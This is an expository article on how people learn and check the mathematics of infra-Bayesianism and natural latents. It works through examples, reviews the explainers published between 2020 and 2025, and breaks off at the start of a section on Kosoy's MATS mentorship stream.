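# Training people to read and check specialised alignment mathematics: infra-Bayesianism, natural abstractions and related work

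## What the two formalisms say and what checking them requires

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want. Much of it is experimental work on existing systems. Agent foundations is the part that uses definitions and proofs to study what an agent is, how one should learn and decide, and what it would take for an agent's concepts to match a person's. It includes infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, and the mathematics of natural abstractions, which John Wentworth began. Few people understand either in detail, and many of those who do are its authors or learned from them.

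Explainers, reading groups, fellowships and mentorship streams are all meant to increase the number of people who can read and check this mathematics. An explainer restates existing research for new readers. In a mentorship stream, trainees work under one researcher on that researcher's agenda. Such training can produce an independent verifier, who can find an error, supply a missing proof or reject a premise without relying on the author's judgement. It can also produce an apprentice, who has learned the formalism (its definitions and theorems) from its author or the author's circle and works on problems they set. One person can be both. A count of graduates doesn't show how many are independent verifiers, and finding that out requires some familiarity with what there is to check.

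### Infra-Bayesianism

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses about its environment and a prior that gives each one a weight. Each hypothesis is a probability distribution over everything the learner might observe. The learner shifts weight towards the hypotheses that best predicted its observations. If one hypothesis is exactly right, theorems guarantee that the learner's predictions approach the truth. Non-realizability means that none of the hypotheses is exactly right. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* notes that this problem is also called prior misspecification or grain of truth.

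In 2021 Kosoy told Daniel Filan, host of the alignment podcast AXRP, that a learner in the real world is always in this position, because the world is more complex than any model the learner could hold. In some cases, adding more hypotheses would not help. A learner that reasons about its own future needs a hypothesis that contains the learner, yet the learner has to be bigger than any hypothesis it can work with. The same problem arises when something in the environment predicts the learner, because the learner cannot also predict the predictor.

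Kosoy and Appel respond by defining a hypothesis as a convex set of probability distributions rather than a single distribution. A convex set contains every mixture of its members. Decision theorists and economists already used such sets, under the name of imprecise probability, and Kosoy and Appel brought them into the theory of reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. The learner values each action at its lowest expected utility across the distributions in the set, and takes the action for which this minimum is highest.

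Suppose the probability that a bit is 1 lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.45, the interval Kosoy used as an illustration in the 2021 interview. Expected utility is linear in that probability, so its minimum is at an endpoint, and we need to check only two distributions, P with 0.3 and Q with 0.45. A bet pays 10 if the bit is 1 and nothing otherwise, while refusing the bet pays 3.5 either way. The bet is worth 3 under P and 4.5 under Q. The learner compares the worst cases, 3 for betting and 3.5 for refusing, and refuses. A Bayesian who gives P and Q equal weight uses a probability of 0.375, values the bet at 3.75, and takes it.

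Refusing guarantees 3.5 wherever in the interval the truth lies, but gives up the extra 1 that the bet would have brought on average if Q were true. Someone could follow every line of the mathematics and still think that is too much to give up. No proof in the theory would settle this disagreement, because it is about a premise.

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, the fourteenth episode of AXRP (2022), Filan asked Kosoy what the learner would lose by averaging over the set. She replied that it is unclear what the average would be in an infinite-dimensional space. Her main objection was that averaging turns the set back into one distribution, so the learner again has guarantees only for environments that its prior covers.

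Kosoy's example is an endless sequence of bits. The even-numbered bits follow a pattern that the learner has a hypothesis for, while the odd-numbered bits match none of its hypotheses. Her point is that the learner can go wrong on the even bits as well as the odd ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the even bits are 1 with probability 0.6, the odd bits are 1 with probability one third, and the learner has two hypotheses of equal weight. Hypothesis A is right about the even bits and treats the odd bits as fair coin flips. Hypothesis B wrongly treats the even bits as fair coin flips and gives the odd bits a 0.4 probability of being 1, which is also wrong but closer than A's estimate.

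To compare them one needs KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which turns up again with natural latents. For a true distribution T and a model M it is

D(T‖M) = Σ T(x) log₂ (T(x)/M(x)),

the amount of evidence, in bits, that an average observation provides against M and for T. It is zero only if M and T are the same. Per pair of bits, A lies 0.082 bits from the truth, all of it on the odd bits. B lies 0.043 bits away, of which 0.029 comes from the even bits. The difference of 0.039 looks trivial. Over a thousand pairs it typically grows to 39 bits, or odds of more than 500 billion to one in favour of B, and by then the learner is all but certain of something false about the even bits.

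A hypothesis that is a set of distributions can describe the even bits without describing the odd bits. For example, it can contain every distribution under which the even bits are 1 with probability 0.6, whatever the odd bits do. The learner holds a prior over several such sets. Kosoy claims that if the true environment lies inside one of them, the learner can find this out and exploit it.

The full theory uses infradistributions, which generalise these sets, because sets alone do not support a consistent rule for updating on new evidence. The mathematicians' wiki nLab has a short definition in its entry *infra-Bayesianism*. To check the theory, a reader needs convex analysis, some measure theory, and the part of learning theory that covers regret bounds. A regret bound is an upper limit on how much a learner loses over time compared with the best policy it could have followed.

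### Natural latents

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of mind will converge on similar high-level concepts. Natural latents are an attempt to identify those concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observables, X1 and X2, but explain them using different latent variables. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain the observables but that is not itself one of them.

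A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions. Mediation means that the observables X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. Redundancy means that either observable alone is enough to recover Λ. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where the observables are the detailed states of two well-separated portions of the gas. Either portion is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the state of one portion gives no further information about the other.

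Real cases meet the conditions only roughly, so Wentworth and Lorell give each condition an error, the KL divergence between the actual joint distribution and the one that would hold if the condition were exact. For mediation, this compares P(X1,X2,Λ) with P(Λ)P(X1|Λ)P(X2|Λ). P(Λ) cancels in their ratio, so the divergence reduces to the conditional mutual information I(X1;X2|Λ), the number of bits X1 still provides about X2 once Λ is known. For redundancy, in the version that allows Λ some randomness of its own, the same step gives I(Λ;X1|X2), which is what X1 adds about Λ once X2 is known, and I(Λ;X2|X1), which is what X2 adds once X1 is known. When all three numbers are small, Λ is a stochastic natural latent.

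A coin of unknown bias illustrates how the numbers work. Before any flips, every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. X1 and X2 are separate batches of flips, and Λ is either the bias itself or the majority outcome of X1, heads or tails.

| Flips in each batch | Λ | Mediation error I(X1;X2∣Λ) | Redundancy error I(Λ;X1∣X2) | Redundancy error I(Λ;X2∣X1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the bias | 0 | 0.20 bits | 0.20 bits |
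| 1000 | the bias | 0 | 0.50 bits | 0.50 bits |
| 1000 | majority of the first batch | 2.9 bits | 0.058 bits | 0 |

The figure of 0.058 comes from *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier post with the same example; the others follow from the uniform prior by direct calculation. The bias always mediates perfectly, because flips are independent given the bias, but redundancy is harder to satisfy. Two single flips share only 0.08 bits, so an error of 0.20 exceeds the shared information that Λ is supposed to explain. The post lists two flips as a case with no good natural latent because they are too little data to identify the bias. Batches of a thousand flips share about 3.9 bits, so an error of half a bit is modest by comparison. Longer batches do not remove this error, because doubling the data always sharpens the estimate of the bias by about the same half bit. The majority outcome nearly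 satisfies redundancy, since either batch nearly always reveals it, but it mediates poorly, because two batches that both came out mostly heads have much more in common than their majority.

The answer also depends on the redundancy condition. For many observables, the post requires only that Λ be recoverable when any single one is missing. If each of a thousand flips counts as a separate observable, the bias easily meets this condition, with an error below 0.001 bits for each flip. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 definition requires each observable on its own to determine Λ, and one flip is far from enough to determine a bias. A reader who applies an example from one text to the other without noticing this difference will get a false result.

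A second easy mistake in the same example is to replace the bias with the exact number of heads among the thousand flips. Anyone who knows that number and 999 of the flips can work out the last one. The error rises from below 0.001 bits to about 0.72, and mediation fails as well. According to the post, the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to depend on this point.

Deterministic natural latents allow no extra randomness. The mediation condition is unchanged, but redundancy now requires H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2) both to be small. The conditional entropy H(Λ|X1) is the number of bits about Λ that someone who has seen X1 still lacks. For the majority outcome the two values are 0 and 0.058. The exact bias fails the test because it has infinitely many digits, and no finite batch of flips determines them all. Rounding it to a few coarse bands would fix this but would weaken mediation somewhat.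 Since I(Λ;X1|X2) cannot exceed H(Λ|X2), a latent that passes the deterministic test also passes the stochastic one. The converse is false for a given Λ. A published proof addressed whether one can always find a different, nearly deterministic latent to replace it, but that proof later failed.

If Alice's latent meets the conditions for being natural, translation is guaranteed, because her latent is a function of any latent Bob uses that also mediates between X1 and X2. Wentworth and Lorell prove that only natural latents have this property, and the argument is short enough to check here. Bob can use X1 itself as his latent, since X1 trivially mediates between X1 and X2, and he can use X2 for the same reason. Alice's latent must be a function of whichever he picks, so each observable alone must determine it, which is the redundancy condition. The theorem assumes that the agents agree on all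 predictions about X1 and X2 and on how to divide the world into X1 and X2. The proof does not show whether a human and an AI system would satisfy these assumptions.

### How many people work on each

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) contains the best published estimates of how many people work on each agenda. It lists three full-time equivalents for the learning-theoretic agenda, Kosoy's wider research programme, which includes infra-Bayesianism, and names Kosoy, Gergely Szücs and Diffractor (the name Appel posts under). For natural abstractions it gives a range of 1 to 10, with Wentworth, David Lorell, Paul Colognese, Sam Eisenstat and Fernando Rosas as examples. The web version of the entry, Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, gives the same range and the same names except Rosas. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public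 information, so the numbers are reliable only to about an order of magnitude. They also list pieces by Brittany Gelb and Marcus Ogren among the year's outputs for the learning-theoretic agenda, so more people have written on it than the reviewers name as working on it.

In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding request, Kosoy sought money to hire a third researcher for her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, and raised nothing. A later comment under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023* (2023), an overview of the programme, says that the number of competent researchers is still the bottleneck and that there are more open problems ready for work than people to take them on.

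In the 2022 interview, Kosoy did not say how many people were working on infra-Bayesianism. Filan introduced Appel as her co-author, and Kosoy spoke of "we" without naming any collaborator. When Filan asked what other people were doing that fitted well with infra-Bayesianism, she said she was "not super aware" of anyone actively doing so, but mentioned a recent post by Abram Demski that touched on a related problem. Filan said that many people he had spoken to were putting off reading the posts because of the mathematics.

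Headcounts of this sort include only people who work on a theory, but others may be able to check it too. Kosoy mentioned in passing a paper by other researchers on reinforcement learning in zero-sum games, a problem that can be shown to be equivalent to a certain infra-Bayesian one. Those researchers could presumably check that part of the theory, even if they had never heard of it. Nobody has published an estimate of how many such people there are.

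### Four kinds of evidence

The scale below is original to this reference and ranks four kinds of evidence that a person can check a formalism, from weakest to strongest.

1. *Restating a result correctly.* The person can explain why the learner in the betting example refuses, or can reproduce the 0.058 bits. A good memory will get someone part of the way here.
2. *Supplying or repairing a proof.* *Natural Latents: The Math* contains a small test of this. Its general theorem bounds one error in the coin example at 0.12 bits, and an exercise asks the reader to track the errors more carefully and bring the bound down to 0.058. There is harder work to hand as well: the post leaves several conjectures unproved, and Kosoy told Filan that the article on infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of her theory to agents that are part of the physical world, contained no proved loss bounds.
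3. *Finding an error or a counterexample.* Two flips of a coin would refute anyone who claimed that every pair of observables has a good natural latent. Anyone can recompute a counterexample, whoever found it and whoever trained them.
4. *Rejecting or revising a definition or premise.* The person shows that a theorem, though correct, is about the wrong thing, or that an assumption has consequences nobody should accept.

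Infra-Bayesian physicalism has a good candidate for the last kind. Its agents care about which computations the universe runs, and a rule called the monotonicity principle lets them prefer only that more computations run. Such an agent cannot want a particular program to stop, even if the program amounts to a person in misery. Kosoy herself called the principle the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework. But it follows from other parts of the theory. The theory's way of detecting computations never lets an agent be certain that a given program is absent, so an agent that reasons from the worst case must treat an unwanted program as running no matter what the agent does. A critic who wants to drop the principle has to say which step of this derivation to reject, which is hardly possible without being able to restate the derivation and navigate the proofs.

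The order is only rough. Spotting a slipped sign takes less skill than repairing a difficult proof. Anyone can reject a premise without understanding it, so a rejection should count only when the critic can show what depends on the premise and what might replace it. If only the author can tell whether a trainee has restated a theorem correctly, the author's approval is the only evidence. Proofs and counterexamples are better evidence because an outsider with the right background can check them.

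A skilled person may also still be tied to the author. The author may have selected them from a pool of applicants, and may choose the problem, supervise the work and decide when it is good enough. The author, or a programme built around the author, may also pay their stipend. None of these ties proves a lack of independence, and a trainee who publishes an error in a mentor's theorem has shown independence despite them. The ties matter most in interpreting a lack of objections. If ten trainees raise no objection to a premise, that is some evidence in its favour, but much less if its author picked all ten from a larger pool and asked each of them to work on its consequences.

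### Learning from the author

The classic source in favour of personal contact is the sociologist Harry Collins's 1974 study of laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, a kind of gas laser. No laboratory he studied succeeded from written sources alone, and all those that succeeded had personal contact with people who already had a working laser. The written accounts left out skills that the builders either did not think to write down or could not describe.

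A good deal of the mathematics in these two fields is not written down, even though a proof is supposed to be complete on the page. Kosoy told Filan that she believed she could derive the ordinary predictions of quantum mechanics within her framework, but had only sketched the argument and, apart from some simple special cases, had not written out enough detail to be fully confident of it. At that time, talking to her was the only way to learn it. She also described a method: start from the strongest simplifying assumptions that leave something non-trivial to prove, prove it, then remove the assumptions one at a time. Newcomers learn to judge which simplifications are harmless by watching someone do it. Talking to an expert is also faster than reading alone. The natural first objection to infra-Bayesianism is that one should simply average over the set, and Kosoy answered it in a few minutes.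 A reader alone with the posts might have taken weeks to find the answer, or might have given up, believing that the theory rested on a mistake.

The laboratories Collins studied could test whether a laser worked, regardless of the teacher's opinion. Trainees in agent foundations can check proofs in a similarly independent way, but they have no such test for whether a definition of an agent is the right one. If a trainee absorbs the author's sense of what is obvious along with the author's techniques, no experiment will expose the part that was wrong.

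Selection and the choice of problems can do this without anyone intending it. People apply to work under a researcher whose premises they already find plausible, and the researcher prefers applicants who see the point of the work. The trainees then work on problems posed within the formalism. A trainee may spend six months proving a regret bound for infra-Bayesian learners, and do it brilliantly, without ever having reason to ask whether worst-case reasoning is the right attitude to uncertainty. When the trainee later explains the theory, listeners hear the same premises from what looks like a second source. In a field of three full-time researchers, after a few rounds of this, everyone competent to judge the premises has learned them from the same person.

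The alternative is to ask outsiders, and there is a precedent. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) collected assessments of work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including one external and two internal reviews of a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on how a formal logic can reason about itself. That paper had appeared at a conference on interactive theorem proving, so a community with the right training already existed. Infra-Bayesianism is close to imprecise probability, and natural latents are close to information theory, so suitable reviewers for both must exist. But outside review takes a lot of time, because the reviewer has to learn the notation first, and an objection may turn out to rest on a misreading that the author could have cleared up quickly.

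Contact with the author probably helps readers most when they are restating results or repairing proofs. Readers who get stuck on these tasks are usually missing a piece of know-how, and a proof can show whether they have learned it. Contact is riskiest when readers are judging a premise, because the author's explanation of why the premise is reasonable is part of what they need to check.

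## Written introductions to infra-Bayesianism, 2020 to 2025

Kosoy and Appel published infra-Bayesianism in August 2020 as a series of long technical posts on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment theory first appears. In the opening post, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel wrote that Kosoy had originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel had typed everything up and filled in the proof sketches. Appel also warned that each post builds on the concepts of the last and that nobody could read them in a single sitting. Kosoy and Appel announced a group read-through on a chat server, where they would answer questions and hoped to find collaborators. Because participants could get this help, it is hard to say how much the posts could have taught on their own.

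The authors now advise newcomers to start elsewhere, because the notation is obsolete and they did not write the posts with teaching in mind. They add that some of the results appear only in these posts. Anyone checking those results still has to learn the old notation.

### The first guides

The first guide by another writer, Adam Shimi's *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (2021), came five months later. Shimi wanted to give readers a map of the sequence so they could explore it themselves, and he thought a careful reading would take between two hours and an afternoon. He had to go back and forth between some twenty Wikipedia pages to follow the measure theory and functional analysis, and he left out some proofs partly because he wasn't sure he understood them. He also asked readers to accept on trust one technical condition in the definition of an infradistribution, because he didn't know exactly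 where it mattered.

He simplified the theory mainly by allowing only finitely many outcomes. A measure is then a list of numbers, one for each outcome, and most of the functional analysis becomes linear algebra. He also noticed that Kosoy and Appel's post on decision theory uses functions that take a policy and return a set, but never states outright that these sets are infradistributions. Readers need to know this to connect the post with the one before it.

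Both authors answered Shimi's questions and commented on his draft, but one of his examples is backwards. It concerns Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a box if it expects you to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects you to also take a second box, which holds a thousand dollars. In the transparent version, you see whether the first box is full before you choose. The predictor fills it only if it expects you to take it alone when you see that it is full.

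One policy takes only the million when the box is full and takes both boxes when it is empty. A second policy takes both boxes whatever it sees. The two policies act alike when the box is empty. Kosoy and Appel call a hypothesis pseudocausal if, roughly, it treats two policies differently only when the difference between them can show up in what happens. A pseudocausal hypothesis must therefore allow "the box is always empty" for both policies or for neither. A perfect predictor violates this, because it leaves the box empty for the second policy and never for the first. Shimi swaps the two cases, with an empty box for the first policy and a full one for the second, but his conclusion that the problem is not pseudocausal is still correct. The copy of his guide on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for alignment research, has no comments, so no reader has recorded the error there.

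Kosoy's interview on AXRP in March 2021 helped people who had given up on the posts understand the material. One of them was Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of new research. He said the interview finally let him understand the sequence well enough to summarise it, but added that he still didn't understand it that well.

Shah also questioned the premise that an agent should plan for the worst case. The theory handles the ordinary Newcomb's problem with the Nirvana trick. Under the agent's hypothesis, the predictor can predict anything, but a false prediction gives the agent infinite reward. An agent that plans for the worst never counts on a false prediction, so it values taking one box at a million and taking both at a thousand. Shah pointed out, as Appel had already told another reader, that an agent planning for the best case reaches the same answers if false predictions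 carry an infinite penalty instead. Because both methods work, success on Newcomb's problem is not an argument for worst-case planning.

One of the theory's developers replied with a different argument. If the true environment lies in one of the agent's sets, and the agent can learn which, it will eventually do at least as well as the worst case over that set. The best case is only an upper limit, so an agent that plans by it has no guarantee. The developer also pointed out that such sets had been used before, and Shah accepted the correction. He still doubted whether a set of distributions can both describe the world and express an attitude to risk, an objection that takes some understanding of the theory to make. This is the best early sign that someone outside the project could argue about a premise, though Shah had Kosoy's help.

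### The 2022 job offer

*Job Offering* (Demski, 2022) advertised for someone to explain infra-Bayesianism again from the ground up. Demski thought the theory very promising, but several people he had talked to had "bounced off" the posts, and he was tempted to call that a near-universal experience. He worked on agent foundations himself and had gone carefully through the first three posts, returning to his notes more than once, but he still wasn't fluent enough to use the ideas confidently in his own research. Applicants needed mathematics, mainly topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis, and reinforcement learning theory was a bonus. They also had to be good editors with judgement about how to present mathematics.

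The comments under the advertisement are the fullest record of the trouble readers had with the theory. One reader gave up after four posts and, on trying again, guessed that the point might be "to put some bayes in your bayes". Another had a background in mathematics and had once been excited about rigorous alignment work, but couldn't tell, without already knowing the theory, whether it was worth the time to learn. A third asked for 5 to 15 self-contained pages that gave the main insight and sacrificed generality. Someone proposed a wiki, arguing that it was too restrictive to require one person to understand the whole theory before contributing.

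Morgan Rogers passed the offer on to a forum of category theorists in *Infrabayesianism* (2022). Rogers had no personal stake in the theory and thought that people used to thinking in categories might spot flaws in its abstractions. Rogers hoped newcomers would find something wrong with the theory, while most of the others who discussed the offer wanted more people to understand it.

A commenter later asked under Demski's post whether it had led to a hire who then produced anything. The person who replied wrote only "Yes" and did not name the hire, so it is unclear which of the later material resulted from the offer.

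### An urn that breaks the obvious update

One commenter under Demski's post gave a good short account of infradistributions as a generalisation of sets of distributions that has a sound rule for updating, but admitted to having forgotten why you can't just update every distribution in the set. Other readers never learned that there was a problem with doing so. A distillation from May 2022 defines an infradistribution simply as a convex set of distributions. When a reader asked whether the set held every distribution consistent with the agent's observations, the author replied that the full theory uses something more complicated. A reader of a later explainer by the pseudonymous Lorxus turned the simple picture into a procedure: keep a set of distributions, drop those that the evidence refutes, and maximise the worst case.

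The idea sounds like infra-Bayesianism, but Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example shows where it goes wrong. The urn contains one red ball and two others, each of which is black or yellow, and someone will draw one ball at random. The agent can bet on "black or yellow" or on "red or yellow", and a winning bet pays 1. Two of the three balls are black or yellow, so the first bet is worth 2/3 for certain. The second is worth 1 if both unknown balls are yellow but only 1/3 if both are black. An agent that plans for the worst therefore takes "black or yellow".

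Suppose the agent can still change its bet after the draw and learns that the ball is not yellow. Every possible urn contains a red ball, so this rules none of them out. The agent keeps every distribution, updates each by Bayes' rule and looks for the worst case again. If both unknown balls were yellow, the drawn ball must be red, so "black or yellow" is now worth 0 in the worst case. The worst case for "red or yellow" is that both were black, which leaves a 1/3 probability that the drawn ball is red. The agent therefore switches to "red or yellow", which is worth at least 1/3 in every case.

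| Stage | Bet | Both unknown balls yellow | Both unknown balls black | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Before the draw | red or yellow | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After "not yellow", distributions updated separately | black or yellow | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| After "not yellow", distributions updated separately | red or yellow | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After "not yellow", infra-Bayesian update | black or yellow | 0 + 2/3 | 2/3 + 0 | 2/3 |
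| After "not yellow", infra-Bayesian update | red or yellow | 1/3 + 2/3 | 1/3 + 0 | 1/3 |

The urn with one ball of each colour always falls between the two extremes, so the table leaves it out.

By switching, the agent ends up with the "red or yellow" bet, which it had decided against. It wins if the ball is yellow, because both bets pay on yellow, and otherwise it wins only on red. Its guarantee has fallen from 2/3 to 1/3. An agent that foresaw this would pay not to hear the news. Decision theorists call such an agent dynamically inconsistent because its plan for a situation differs from what it chooses when the situation arises.

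The update lost two pieces of information. One is the probability that each distribution gave to the news. "Not yellow" had probability 1 for the urn with two black balls and 1/3 for the urn with two yellow balls, but Bayes' rule rescales both to 1. If the agent does not rescale, red keeps its original weight of 1/3 in both cases, while black has weight 2/3 with two black balls and 0 with two yellow balls. The worst case is still 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so keeping the original weights is not enough to repair the plan.

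The other is the payoff on the branch that the news ruled out. If the ball had been yellow, either bet would have paid 1. This branch was worth 2/3 with two yellow balls and nothing with two black balls. Adding these amounts to the unnormalised values gives the last two rows of the table. "Black or yellow" is again worth 2/3 in every case, while "red or yellow" has a worst case of 1/3, so the agent keeps its first choice.

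This is why Kosoy and Appel replaced distributions with pairs, each consisting of a constant and a measure that need not sum to 1. Kosoy explained to Filan in the 2021 interview that the size of the measure represents how likely the agent originally thought it was to end up on this branch, and the constant represents the expected utility on the other branches. The full rule then rescales the whole set together, so that a payoff of 0 on the remaining branch is worth 0 and a payoff of 1 is worth 1. In the urn example, both are already true, so the rescaling changes nothing.

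In the opening post of the 2020 sequence, Appel used a different example, in which the constant alone determines the agent's choice. The agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". In one environment, COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and nothing otherwise. In the other, REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 on tails whatever it says, and on heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and nothing for saying "heads". Always saying "tails" guarantees an expected reward of 0.5, while naming the true side guarantees only 0.25. Heads is equally likely in both environments, and after it comes up either answer could earn 0, so an agent that considers only this branch is indifferent. If the agent also counts what the tails branch contributes to its expected reward, 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, the worst cases are 0.5 for "tails" and 0.25 for "heads", the same as before the toss.

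The repair has a drawback that the short explanations tend to leave out. If yellow had paid nothing on either bet, the agent would prefer red to black before the draw, because the worst-case expected payoff is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and it would still prefer red after hearing "not yellow". This is the opposite of the choice it makes when yellow pays, even though the urn and the news are the same. An ordinary Bayesian update on the news doesn't depend on payoffs, but an infra-Bayesian agent's beliefs after the update depend on what it would have gained in a case that did not happen. Critics of worst-case planning can use this as another argument.

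In the same comment thread, one of the theory's authors corrected the thread on where the rule came from, writing that it already appears, in a different form, in 1993 work by the economic theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. People trained in economic theory could check this part of infra-Bayesianism, then, without learning it from Kosoy. In a further reply, an author also doubted that the update rule was as necessary as Demski's commenters claimed. The reply said that good learning algorithms mattered more in practice, and that the first results on those pointed to a narrower class of objects than convex sets. By 2022, a newcomer could spend weeks learning mathematics that its inventors were no longer sure they needed.

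### Exercises, videos and later introductions

Appel came to think that people would learn more from solving problems than from working through the old posts, and drafted a set of exercises. Few people commented on the draft, since they had to do all the problems to say anything useful. *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022), the first sheet, came out in September 2022. Jack Parker, Connall Garrod and Thomas Larsen had added proof sketches, definitions and commentary during a summer fellowship, and others had tried out the problems. Appel aimed the sheet at people who wanted to write their own proofs, and thought the existing posts served them badly.

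The exercises lead to what Appel calls the Fundamental Theorem of Inframeasures. It concerns rules that assign a value to each possible bet and meet four conditions: improving a bet never lowers its value, values don't change faster than payoffs do, a bet paying nothing has a value of at least 0, and a mixture of two bets is worth at least the average of their separate values (concavity). By the theorem, any such rule amounts to taking the worst case over some set of the pairs described above.

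The urn example illustrates concavity. A bet on black alone is worth 0 in the worst case, and so is a bet on yellow alone. Half of each pays 1/2 whenever the ball is not red, which gives an expected value of 1/3 whatever the split between black and yellow. The agent prefers this mixture to either bet alone because each bet offsets the other's worst case. A reader who has proved the theorem knows that worst-case planning follows from its conditions rather than being a separate assumption, and that concavity is the condition to debate.

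Parker and Garrod also made a series of videos for people who wanted an overview. They reported spending about 400 hours between them learning the theory, mostly on Appel's exercises, and another 320 or so writing, shooting and editing the videos. Appel mentored the project, and Kosoy checked the last four parts for accuracy. The first four parts cover background that viewers may lack, so the series requires much less preparation than the exercises. The 400 hours is the only published figure for how long it takes to learn infra-Bayesianism, and it comes from two people who had help from the theory's inventors.

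Prizes were another way to attract people. Under Demski's advertisement, one commenter had objected that a long project was a poor bet if subjective judgement decided the winner. Another had replied that the work could be split up, and guessed that a few tasks of 100 hours each might need $50,000 to $100,000. In September 2022 ALTER, an Israeli non-profit, announced a prize and what it called a fast track to alignment research. A much smaller contest in March 2023 offered $500 for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory, which made sense given the theory's close link to zero-sum games.

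Later introductions tried to assume less background. David Matolcsi, who had studied the theory in Kosoy's mentorship stream and written a mostly critical review of it, published *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism* in April 2023. CharlesRW, another pseudonymous writer, wrote an introduction aimed at the level of a high-school probability class. Its small calculations, with answers at the back, are the only exercises for someone who can't yet write proofs. CharlesRW posted the text about 80% finished, with some answers missing, and asked readers to report errors.

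Kosoy and Appel now recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) in place of their own introduction. Gelb had already helped with Parker and Garrod's videos. The first part, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, starts from non-realizability and explains why an agent might need something other than a prior over exact hypotheses. The second part, from May 2025, teaches ordinary reinforcement learning theory and contains no infra-Bayesianism. It covers policies, regret, traps (mistakes from which the agent cannot recover) and learnability, which asks whether an agent can eventually do about as well as if it had known the true environment from the start. Kosoy and Appel's first readers needed to know most of this already.

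The third part, published that August, generalises the same concepts using credal sets, the established name for convex sets of distributions. Credal sets are simpler than the pairs used in the 2020 sequence, and Kosoy told Filan in 2021 that an agent can work with them as long as it fixes its whole policy in advance and doesn't update. A newcomer who begins with Gelb can therefore reach results about learning before dealing with the urn problem. Earlier explainers offered convex sets as a simplified picture, but this part uses them as a starting point and gives definitions that a reader can use.

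### What readers left behind

Finishing an explainer leaves no record of what the reader understood. One reader said the AXRP interview was the first account they didn't give up on, but that reports only a feeling of understanding. Another was at least testing a guess with "some bayes in your bayes". People who wrote explainers left more evidence than their readers, but in most cases Kosoy or Appel checked their work before it appeared. A correct passage in Shimi's guide may therefore reflect Shimi's own understanding or a good answer from Appel. Shimi says that the geometric picture of infradistributions, one of the best parts of the guide, came from a conversation with Appel.

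By contrast, readers posted their solutions to the exercises. Under *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, one reader announced a complete set of solutions on a blog and invited others to find errors. Another gave a shorter proof for one of the problems, proposed a better definition of the infimum (the greatest lower bound) to go with it, and asked whether the result extended further. A third worked through most of the sheet in a long comment, skipping parts that looked repetitive, and was pleased that worst-case selection emerged at the end without having been assumed.

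Readers also found mistakes. One noticed that the definition of a vector space omitted the condition that multiplying a vector by b and then by a gives the same result as multiplying it once by ab. Another pointed out that the sheet used "affine" for mixtures whose weights lie between 0 and 1, where "convex" would be more precise. These are small corrections to a teaching text and don't affect the theory.

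Posting solutions also lets other people check them. The long comment tries to prove a standard result that the sheet relies on, that a flat boundary separates a closed convex set S from any point v outside it. The solver moves the origin to the point of S nearest to v and takes any other point w in S. The projection of v onto the line through the origin and w is cw, where c = ⟨v,w⟩/|w|². The solver claims that cw must lie in S whenever c is between −1 and 1, because it is a mixture of the origin and w. But cw is such a mixture only when c is between 0 and 1. If c is negative, cw is on the opposite side of the origin from w and may lie outside S, so the solver's contradiction for this case does not follow.

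The result is still true, and the proof can be fixed in a few lines. Suppose c is positive. If c is at most 1, then cw is in S and is nearer to v than the origin is. If c is greater than 1, then w is nearer. Both cases contradict the choice of the origin as the nearest point, so c is never positive, and the boundary through the origin at right angles to v has all of S on the other side. Nobody in the thread mentioned the slip. The solver had supplied proofs, which are good evidence of competence on the scale in the first section, but the slip shows why somebody else still had to read them.

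Appel acknowledged that this first sheet is fairly far from much of the later work. Its problems test convex analysis and a little measure theory, but not regret bounds or infra-Bayesian physicalism, where the theory's claims about AI are harder to check. A strong mathematics student could solve them without an opinion on alignment. In the same thread, one reader asked for a list of open problems and asked whether the authors would submit the theory to a peer-reviewed journal, since citable work might attract researchers able to contribute. Kosoy had told Filan in 2021 that she expected to write several papers. A post in April 2025 announced one, on infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory.

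## Vanessa Kosoy's mentorship stream at MATS

Parker and Garrod spent about 400 hours learning infra-Bayesianism, with help from its inventors. MATS, a training programme that pairs junior alignment researchers with mentors for several months, let Kosoy offer such help to a group. She mentored one cohort in the winter of 2022–23, when the programme was still called SERI MATS, and another in the winter of 2023–24. Both cohorts worked on her learning-theoretic agenda.

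### Admission and teaching

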